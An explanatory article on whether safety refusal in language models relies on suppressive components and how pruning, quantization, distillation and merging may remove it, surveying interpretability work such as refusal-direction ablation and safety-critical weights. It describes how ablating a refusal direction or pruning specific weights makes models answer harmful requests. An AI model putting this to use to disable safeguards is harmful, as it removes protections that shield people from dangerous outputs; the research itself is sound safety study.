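# Suppressive safety mechanisms in language models and how compression breaks them

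## Safety training and model compression

Safety training teaches a language model to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Compression makes a trained model smaller or cheaper to run. Engineers delete some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training), store the weights less precisely, or train a smaller model to copy it. They then usually check that the compressed model still answers ordinary questions well.

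A model that declines to explain something may have lost the ability to explain it, or it may have kept the ability and learned to suppress it. In the second case, the suppression depends on some of the model's weights, so damaging those weights should release the behavior. Compression is a mild, deliberate form of damage. Its designers try to preserve ordinary abilities, but usually not refusal. Researchers call a part of a model a suppressive (or inhibitory) component if it normally makes some behavior less likely. If refusal depends on such components, compression might remove them before it removes the behavior they suppress.

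### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers.

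A layer has two parts. Its attention heads work side by side and move information from one token's stream to another's. Its neurons, which sit in a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then process each token separately. For the stream $x$ at one token, the two steps are

$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}),$$

where the attention term also draws on earlier tokens. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a raw score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

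A layer can delete information from the residual stream by adding the negative of that information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this to information that an earlier layer wrote. They interpreted this as a way to free up room in the stream, and it had nothing to do with safety. But it shows how a component could suppress something, since removing the component would leave whatever it was cancelling in the stream.

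### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It picks up whatever the text contains, including dangerous chemistry. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate good answers to sample requests, including some refusals. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the better one.

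Classic preference training fits a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well on those predictions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that doesn't need the separate model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other one, with larger steps on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. In safety training, the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal.

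Nothing in this asks the model to forget. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe: a good model should be aware of it, but should not assert it half the time. The mathematics of the objective points the same way. Its ideal solution gives an answer $y$ to a request $x$ the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

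where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $r$ is the answer's reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a harmful answer whose reward is one point below the refusal's. Training makes that answer about 22,000 times less likely relative to the refusal than it was before, and it never brings the probability to zero. The formula covers only outputs, though, and several internal arrangements could produce the same probabilities.

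### How researchers score refusal

To measure refusal, researchers give a model a fixed set of harmful requests and calculate the share it answers. This share is the harmful compliance rate, though many papers call it the attack success rate even when no attack is involved. The result depends on how researchers identify refusals. The simpler method is phrase matching. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) searches each response for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry" and counts a response without any of them as compliance. The other method, which takes more compute, is to have a second language model judge each response.

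Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, applied both methods to Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 426 harmful requests. The methods gave similar compliance rates, with 38.3% by phrase matching and 35.9% by the judge for the original model, and 46.2% and 44.1% for a compressed version. The choice of judge may matter more. In another of their experiments, the original model's compliance rate was 14.7% under a different judge, on 300 requests from the same benchmark. That experiment also included worked examples in the prompt, so the change of judge does not explain the whole gap.

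Compression can also make compliance rates misleading, because a broken model may produce incoherent text instead of a proper refusal. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed the still smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits per weight, 42% of its responses to harmful requests were incoherent, compared with 3% before. One got stuck in a loop around the word "insinuating". Phrase matching is liable to count such responses as compliance because they contain no apology. A compressed model's compliance rate therefore means little without a check that its responses make sense and a comparison with the uncompressed model on the same prompts and settings.

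### Why people compress models

The most obvious reason to compress a model is to save memory. The 175 billion weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, take up 326 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, according to *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022). No single graphics processor of the time could hold them at that size, but one could at 3 or 4 bits per weight. Smaller weights also save time and energy, because a model has to move its weights from memory to the processor for each token it produces. Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, measured energy savings of up to four times on short outputs, compared with 32-bit weights. A model small enough for a laptop or phone also works offline and keeps the user's text private, and *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) argues for compression largely on these grounds.

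Compression can leave a model's ordinary abilities almost unchanged. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) used a common 4-bit format to shrink Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, originally about 15 gigabytes, by 69%. Its average score over five benchmarks fell only from 69.5 to 69.2. Those benchmarks cover arithmetic, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness, but not refusal.

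For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the compressed version is often the one people run. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, up to August 2025. They found that use of quantized models had grown about fivefold and that new intermediaries had appeared who compress and repackage other people's models. So the volunteer who compressed a model may have no connection to the organization that did its safety training.

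A model file may also be published without being tested. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites a count of more than 320,000 publicly reachable services running self-hosted language models, nearly half of them through Ollama. Patodiya then tested whether 305 files from Ollama's official library could write code. Seven were useless, with six solving none of 164 standard tasks and the other solving six. The registry pages and file metadata recorded no functional test. If a file that fails at its main task can be published, one that no longer refuses harmful requests could be published even more easily.

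### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes larger parts of the network. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and therefore four weights:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output A | 0.70 | −0.32 |
| To output B | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. To remove half of these weights, it deletes −0.32 and 0.44, so the layer now ignores input 2. This is sensible if the two inputs are about equally large, but in large language models a few features of the residual stream are often about a hundred times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of those features can have a large effect on the layer's output.

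Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built their method, Wanda, around this. Wanda gives each weight an importance score, an estimate of how much would change without it:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

The first factor is the size of the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and the second is the norm (overall size) of input $j$ on a sample of text called calibration data. Suppose the norms are 1 for input 1 and 4 for input 2. Output A's weights then score 0.70 and 1.28, and output B's score 0.56 and 1.76. Wanda compares weights within each output and removes the one with the lower score, so it removes the weights that score 0.70 and 0.56, which are the two that magnitude pruning keeps. If the inputs are 1 and 4, magnitude pruning changes the two outputs by 1.28 and 1.76, while Wanda changes them by 0.70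 and 0.56.

The choice of pruning method makes a large difference on real models. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy barely changed with Wanda, falling from 67.1% to 67.0%.

Their calibration data was 128 passages of general web text. Wanda's score measures a weight's importance for the calibration text, so the choice of text matters for refusal. Suppose input 1 in the table is a signal that is strong on harmful requests and close to zero otherwise. Web text rarely activates it, so its norm is small and Wanda deletes both weights that depend on it. If the calibration data included enough harmful requests to raise that norm to 10, the same two weights would score 7.0 and 5.6, and Wanda would keep them.

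Structured pruning removes whole neurons, heads or layers instead of scattered weights, which makes the model smaller on any hardware.

### Quantization

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. In the simplest 4-bit format that Kurt describes, each block of 32 weights shares one scale, and each weight is rounded to one of 16 multiples of that scale, from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.1, the four weights in the table become 0.7, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. If safety training had raised the last weight from 0.42 to 0.44, quantization would erase the change, because both values round to 0.4.

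Discussions of quantization often mention GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF. GPTQ, from Frantar and colleagues, rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to keep the layer's output on calibration data close to the original. AWQ, from Lin and colleagues, scales up the weights that multiply the largest inputs before rounding and scales those inputs down to match, which reduces rounding error where it would do the most harm. GGUF is a file format, not a rounding method. It is used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and can store weights at various precisions, rounded with or without calibration data.

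AWQ is based on the finding that a small share of a model's weights matters far more than the rest. Rounding a 6.7-billion-parameter model to 3 bits raised its perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) from 10.9 to 23.5. Doubling the most important 1% of channels before rounding lowered it to 11.9. Lin and colleagues had to identify those channels from the inputs, because choosing them by the size of their weights helped hardly more than choosing at random.

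Calibration can determine whether a quantized model works at all. Patodiya rebuilt one of the useless coding models from the same original weights at several low precisions, with and without an importance matrix (llama.cpp's term for statistics from calibration text that guide the rounding). At three of the precisions, using the matrix raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks out of 164.

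### Distillation and merging

Distillation trains a small student model to match the outputs of a larger teacher. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 90% as the next token and the student gives it 60%, training raises the student's figure. The student copies what the teacher does on the training prompts, so it gets direct practice at refusing only if the teacher refuses some of those prompts. Developers also combine distillation with structured pruning, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes for a Polish-language model.

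Merging does not make a model smaller. It combines several models into one by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training, and it belongs here because it too can alter the weights behind refusal without anyone intending it. The basic form is a weighted average,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2,$$

so a weight of 0.7 in one model and 0.3 in the other becomes 0.5 when $\alpha$ is one half. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain, this works best for models that developers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning moves weights only a little, so a given neuron still does roughly the same job in both. Two models with separate pretraining have no such correspondence, and averaging them mixes unrelated parts.

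### Three possible results of safety training

What any of these operations does to refusal depends on what safety training did in the first place.

Safety training may have erased the model's ability to give competent harmful answers. If so, compression might make the model ramble instead of refusing, but it could not restore that ability.

Alternatively, the capability may be intact but suppressed by another component of the model. For example, a harmful answer might have a raw score of 8 and a refusal a score of 5. If the suppressor subtracts 4 from the harmful answer's score, that score falls to 4 and the model refuses. Without the suppressor, the model gives the harmful answer, while its ordinary abilities hardly change.

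Alternatively, refusal may be a separate behavior that outscores the harmful answer without suppressing it. The scores are again 5 and 4, but here 4 is the harmful answer's full score. Damage that takes 2 points off the refusal alone lets the harmful answer win, 4 to 3, while damage that takes 2 points off both leaves the refusal ahead.

Suppression and competition produce similar behavior, and damage can make a model compliant under either one. Answer probabilities can't distinguish them, because lowering one answer's probability raises the other's. The test is to remove the suspected component and measure the harmful answer's raw score, which should rise under suppression and stay the same under competition.

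Early evidence suggests that safety training does not erase what a model learned in pretraining, at least for toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT2-medium, a small older model, less toxic. They found that the capabilities from pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they could return the model to its toxic behavior. How the bypass works is less clear. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested the explanation that DPO works by quieting a few toxic neurons and found it incomplete in four models, including GPT2-medium, so looking only for a few such neurons may miss much of what training changed. Toxicity is also only a stand-in for refusal, since a model can become less toxic without learning to refuse requests.

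## What a suppressive component is, and known examples

Almost every part of a language model makes some outputs less likely, if only by raising the scores of others. For a component to count as suppressing a behavior B, three things should hold:

1. When the component works normally, B is less probable because B's own raw score is lower.
2. The rest of the model can still produce B without the component.
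3. Taking the component out brings B back, with no further training.

Researchers call the raw scores logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a drop in one logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024) subtract the average logit for this reason in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Other researchers compare the logits of two candidate answers.

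It is hard to check that the rest of the model can still produce B. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the residual stream. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) applied probes to Llama-3.1-8B under instructions to avoid a concept, and discarded any answer that named the concept anyway. Averaged over all tokens, the probes' scores for the concept were up to 0.63 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than in matched prompts that left it out. Part of this gap is expected because a prompt that forbids a word contains the word, but a gap of up to 0.53 remained when the prompt described the concept without naming it. However, a probe shows only that information is present, and a model can represent a topic without being able to write a competent answer about it.

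The condition about training is needed because training can build an ability as well as uncover one. Researchers may take the component out by setting its output to zero, replacing that output with its average, or swapping in the component's output on unrelated text. The choice matters because setting the output to zero tends to disturb the rest of the model more than using the average does.

### Telling a suppressor from a promoter

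A large model has billions of weights, and removing them one at a time to see what happens would take far too long. Importance scores estimate the result instead. Take a loss $L$ that is low when the model produces B. The standard estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a weight $w$ increases:

$$L(\text{without } w) \approx L - w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

The product $w \cdot \partial L/\partial w$ is a signed importance score. If it is positive, removing the weight should lower the loss on B and make B more likely, so the weight was suppressing B. If it is negative, the weight was promoting B.

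Suppose a model has two weights, 2 and −2, and each multiplies an input of 1. The sum of the two products is B's logit minus the logit of the only alternative. This sum is zero, so B has a probability of 50%. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, its gradient with respect to each weight is −0.5.

| | Promoter | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
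| Signed score | −1 | 1 |
| Absolute score | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of B after removal | 12% | 88% |

The absolute score is the same for both weights, although deleting one makes B rare and deleting the other makes it the usual output. The signed score gets the direction right but only estimates the size of the change. It predicts that the loss will move by 1 in each case, but deleting one weight raises the loss by 1.43 and deleting the other lowers it by 0.57. Looking for negative weights would not reliably find the suppressive ones, because a weight of −2 on an input of −1 promotes B.

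Wanda's score multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input, so these two weights also tie. A pruning method that ignores sign has no built-in bias toward deleting suppressors, which counts against a simple version of the worry about compression. If suppression does fail first, there must be another reason. The suppressing weights may be smaller, the calibration text may rarely activate them, or the model may have fewer of them.

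Whether a weight counts as suppressive also depends on the behavior being considered. A weight that suppresses harmful answers promotes refusals, and a model can contain other weights that inhibit refusal.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The best-understood suppressor in a language model is L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10), an attention head in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a 2019 OpenAI model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies this head, whose function is unrelated to safety.

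Given the text "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", because words that have appeared once often appear again. By layer 10, that prediction is in the residual stream at the word "and". Like any attention head, L10H7 computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token, and draws information from where they match best. Its query reflects the predicted word, so the best match is the earlier "love". The head then adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

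McDougall and colleagues first checked both halves of this account in the weights, without running any text through the model. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token matched that token better than any other. For 84.70%, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits fell most. Results were similar on real web text, where a token that the head attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

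They then asked how much of the head's work copy suppression explains. They kept the head's attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. They measured how far the model's predictions moved as a result, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For comparison, they measured the movement when they replaced all of the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. The share explained is

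$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head replaced}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The share rises to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions where the head matters most. Nearly a quarter of the overall effect remains unexplained, and the account does not predict how strongly the head will act in a given context.

L10H7 fits the definition well. It directly lowers the copied token's logit, and the earlier layers that produce the prediction it counteracts work without it. McDougall and colleagues sampled the predictions that worsened most when they removed the head, and 80% were cases of copy suppression. In one, the text continued with "passwords", and the head had been suppressing a repeat of "Adobe". The researchers do not know why training produces such heads. The heads may curb overconfidence, since removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from overconfident to underconfident.

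Ordinary text is full of repeated words, so L10H7 is active on almost any calibration text, unlike a component that acts only on harmful requests. A compression method that preserves performance on calibration text is therefore more likely to preserve the head.

### How a suppressing head develops

If a suppressor is separate from the behavior it suppresses, the behavior could develop before the suppressor does. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found a stage of training at which the behavior is present without its suppressor. They studied Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. Their test sentences resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They scored each model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

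After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters (weights) preferred the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, well below chance, and the average logit difference was −0.753. Some heads were already copying the repeated name to the output, and replacing their contributions with averages raised the logit difference by 0.804. The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model was still almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on that name's second mention. That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training, when the logit difference had risen to 3.790.

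The model's error on general text fell steadily while it was getting the names wrong, so anyone who tracked only that error would have missed the problem. Someone who checks a compressed model only on general text could miss a similar problem.

To test the head's importance, Dahiya and Blondin first put its final weights into the 2,000-step snapshot. The logit difference, which measures the model's preference for the correct name, rose from −0.753 to 0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. They then replaced the head's output in the finished model with an average. The logit difference fell 70%, from 3.790 to about 1.13, but the model still chose the correct name on 78% of prompts. Larger models lost less, with accuracy at 90% for 410 million parameters and 99% for 1 billion.

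So even the strongest suppressor in these models does not determine the answer by itself. The result also shows that counting right and wrong answers can miss a large internal change. A compressed model might refuse as often as before, but with a much smaller margin between refusing and answering.

### Self-repair

Behavior can also survive the loss of a component because other components make up for it. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it by comparing a component's direct effect, the amount it adds to a logit by itself, with what happens to the logit when they remove the component:

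$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the amount the rest of the model restored.

Suppressors are one cause of self-repair. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later suppressor responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the suppressor's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. McDougall and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of sentence about names. When they removed three heads that copy the correct name to the output, two suppressing heads, including L10H7, accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

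Suppressors can also back each other up. The other suppressing head in that experiment, L11H10, sits one layer after L10H7. It adds little suppression when L10H7 has already suppressed a token, but more when L10H7 is missing. In the earlier example, a harmful answer scores 8 and a refusal scores 5, until a suppressor subtracts 4 from the harmful answer. If an experimenter removes that suppressor and a backup subtracts 3.5 in its place, the harmful answer scores 4.5 and the model still refuses. The experimenter would record a change of 0.5 for a component with a direct effect of 4, and might conclude that it hardly matters. Removing the backup as well would make the model give the harmful answer.

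Compression alters many components at once, so it can damage both a suppressor and its backup. Experiments that remove one component at a time may therefore underestimate the damage compression can do.

Some self-repair is an arithmetic side effect of LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size before the final matrix turns it into logits. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains comes out larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the stream on all of those tokens, while replacing it with output from unrelated text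 shrank the stream on 91% of them. Pruning a whole head amounts to setting its output to zero, so it can cause the same rescaling.

Self-repair for a single head can also vary between tokens, from almost nothing to more than the head's original contribution. A small change after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component was unimportant.

### Toxicity after DPO

L10H7 formed during pretraining, but refusal comes mostly from later training, which may produce a different kind of suppression. The work on DPO and toxicity describes one case in detail.

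A layer's MLP adds up the outputs of its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Each neuron has an input pattern $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream $x$, and an output vector $v_i$, which it adds to the stream. The function $\sigma$ keeps the response near zero unless the stream matches the pattern. In GPT2-medium, Lee and colleagues found neurons whose output vectors promote swear words and insults. DPO cut the model's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these neurons almost unchanged. Tiny adjustments to many neurons in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' input patterns, so those neurons responded less.

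Lee and colleagues then made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458 without any training or loss of fluency. This is good evidence that the mechanism for producing toxic text was intact. It is weaker evidence of a suppressive component, because the experiment strengthened the toxic neurons without removing the offset.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* measured how much of DPO's effect comes from the toxic neurons. In each pre-DPO model, it set only those neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. If DPO works by making these neurons less active, this change should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. Changing the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT2-medium and between 2.5% and 16.5% in three newer models.

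The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it. Among the neurons that moved away, those that promote toxic content had become less active, and those that promote its opposite had become more active. Setting only these neurons to their activation levels after DPO lowered GPT2-medium's toxicity to 0.139, compared with 0.210 for DPO, probably because this left out the neurons that had moved towards toxicity.

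Anti-toxic neurons, which write the opposite of toxic content, are the closest examples here to suppressive components. But in Llama-3.1-8B, about 120,000 of them helped reduce toxicity, each by a small amount. Classifying neurons as toxic or anti-toxic also assumes that toxicity is one direction in the residual stream. When the same researchers tried three directions in GPT2-medium, a neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

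The spread alone does not justify their suggestion that a small disruption anywhere in the model could release the toxic behavior. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little, losing a few at random should barely change the total. Damage that affects all the small shifts at once, as coarse rounding might, would be more dangerous.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Fine-tuning can also make a much more concentrated change. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial strings of letters, so that they knew what each model had learned. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count the a's in a string, with almost no practice at counting b's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, on strings where the b's always outnumbered the a's by one. The model could get every answer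 right by counting the a's and adding one.

Jain and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had kept the old ability and added only this last step, which they call a wrapper. To find it, they looked for the neurons whose removal would most reduce the loss on counting a's. The sign of this criterion matters, because an absolute score would also have selected the neurons that do the counting. Pruning just 5 to 15 neurons made the model much better at counting a's again and worse at the new task. They also trained probes on the fine-tuned model and could still recover the number of a's from its internal states.

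A wrapper of this kind doesn't quite suppress the old answer, because it converts it into a new one, but deleting the wrapper exposes the old ability just as deleting a suppressive component would. The result also depends on gentle fine-tuning, since probes recovered the old count less well when the training steps were larger and the same shortcut was available.

Jain and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists and then retrained them to include twists. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the fine-tuning method, compared with 31% for a model whose pretraining had contained no twists. By 3,000 steps the comparison model had reached 81%, about the same as most of the others. Quick recovery suggests that an ability survived fine-tuning, but after enough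 training a recovered ability looks the same as a new one. The pruning result comes from the counting models, while the evidence from the story models comes from probes and retraining.

Lee and colleagues conjecture about why the change they studied was spread out while the wrapper was concentrated. DPO penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point, which favors tiny changes in many places. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it can make large changes in a few places. The difference matters because safety training often uses both methods, and pruning could delete a concentrated safeguard all at once, while a diffuse one should weaken more gradually.

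### When declining is the default

A suppressor can also hold back a refusal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it replies that it can find no record of such a person.

Researchers traced the difference to features, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognizable concept. One group of features makes the model more likely to say it can't answer, and these features become active by default when a user asks a question. When the question is about a familiar person or subject, "known answer" features inhibit them and the model answers. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them in the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty.

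This explanation is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the natural activity. The explanation does help account for some of the model's mistakes. When the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the known-answer features, which apparently inhibited the default even though the model lacked the answer.

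In this circuit, the suppressive components allow the model to answer. Damaging them would make the model decline questions it could have answered correctly, while damaging the default would make it invent more answers. Losing a suppressor can therefore make a model more or less cautious, depending on what the component suppressed.

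## Does refusal work by suppression?

A small change to a model's internal activity or its weights can make it answer requests it normally refuses, with no further training. This meets two of the three conditions for suppression. Experiments rarely test the remaining condition, that the altered component was lowering the harmful answer's own raw score, so what looks like suppression may be competition.

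### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activity of 13 chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over the requests in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p),$$

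where $x(p)$ is the stream on request $p$, $H$ is the set of harmful requests and $S$ is the set of harmless ones. The difference $r$ is the refusal direction. Suppose the stream had only three numbers, averaging (2, 5, 1) on harmful requests and (2, 1, 1) on harmless ones. Then $r$ is (0, 4, 0), and the second number carries the whole difference. In a real model the direction mixes thousands of numbers.

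Arditi and colleagues then ran two tests. In the first, they removed the part of the stream along this direction and gave the models 100 harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of them, but with that part removed, they mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. Refusal therefore depends on the direction. In the second test, they added $r$ to the stream on harmless requests, and the models refused those too. So adding $r$ is enough to trigger refusal, as long as the rest of the network is intact.

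Removing the direction does little harm to most abilities. The main exception is performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) repeated the intervention on seven models and found that TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points.

These results are hard to reconcile with erasure, because removing one direction could not give a model knowledge that training had deleted. They are weaker evidence about how refusal overrides answering. Adding the direction to a request for a soup recipe makes the model refuse, even though there is no harmful content to hold back, so the direction must either promote refusal itself or inhibit answering in general.

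### More than one direction

Later work has found that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions using optimization rather than by averaging activity. They looked for directions where adding more steadily increases refusal, and where removing the direction changes the model's responses to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. They found cones of directions that all control refusal. A cone is the set of directions made by mixing a few perpendicular ones in any positive proportions.

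Two perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because removing one in an early layer may change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore count two directions as independent only if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected, and they found several refusal directions that meet this stricter test.

Removing any one direction in a cone is enough to break refusal, so the independent directions don't simply act as backups for each other. A threshold could explain this. If refusal needs a total signal of 5 and two directions supply 3 each, removing either one leaves only 3, so each extra direction adds another way to break refusal.

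There is also evidence of real backups. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features whose removal turns a refusal into an answer. They found redundant features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, much like the backup head in GPT-2 Small. A model could have thresholds at some steps and backups at others.

The directions also vary with the kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This is probably because the categories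 share a core set of refusal features, and each adds its own features that mostly affect the style of the refusal.

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is not linear. They projected the activity of six small models into a few dimensions and measured how well harmful and harmless requests separated, on a scale where 0 means no separation and −1 means very strong separation. The best values were −0.40 to −0.51 with a linear projection and −0.60 to −0.89 with nonlinear ones. This is weak evidence, because the nonlinear methods try to keep neighboring points together, so tighter clusters are partly to be expected, and the experiment didn't test whether the extra structure affects refusal. A further complication is that written reasoning before an answer disrupts simple steering, as *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found.

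### Recognizing harm and refusing

Subtracting averages captures everything that differs between the two groups of requests, including the model's recognition that some of them are harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues that separated this recognition from refusal. They found a harmfulness direction in the stream at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens just after it. Some prompts stopped a model from refusing without removing its internal representation of harm.

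*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the same split in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The harmfulness signal separated the two kinds of request by about five standard deviations, and its direction was about 81 degrees from the refusal direction (a cosine of 0.16). But refusal depended specifically on harm in only two of four models, and for one of those the evidence was only correlational. A third model responded to moral content more broadly, and the fourth was unclear.

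The same work shows why such experiments need controls. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B along its harm direction seemed to flip 23% of its judgments, but the effect disappeared in a stricter test that matched the size of the push and compared it with a random direction. The researchers consider the effect causal in Qwen2.5-14B, where 33% of judgments flipped.

If recognition and refusal are separate, damage could impair a model's refusal of harmful requests while leaving its recognition of them intact. A probe trained to detect harm would not reveal the impaired refusal.

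### Weights that refusal depends on

A direction is a pattern of activity that many weights produce and many others take as input, whereas compression changes the weights themselves. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied which weights refusal depends on in Llama-2-chat, an older Meta model with extensive safety training. They gave every weight two importance scores, one based on the model's own refusals of 420 harmful requests and the other on ordinary instructions and answers. Both scores were absolute, so they did not show whether a weight helps or hinders.

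Many weights score highly for both refusals and ordinary answers, because refusing a request still requires understanding it and writing a grammatical sentence. The researchers therefore took what they call a set difference, keeping the weights that ranked high for refusals and dropping any that also ranked high for ordinary answers. If weight A scores 9 on refusals and 9 on ordinary answers, and weight B scores 8 and 1, both matter for refusal but only B is kept.

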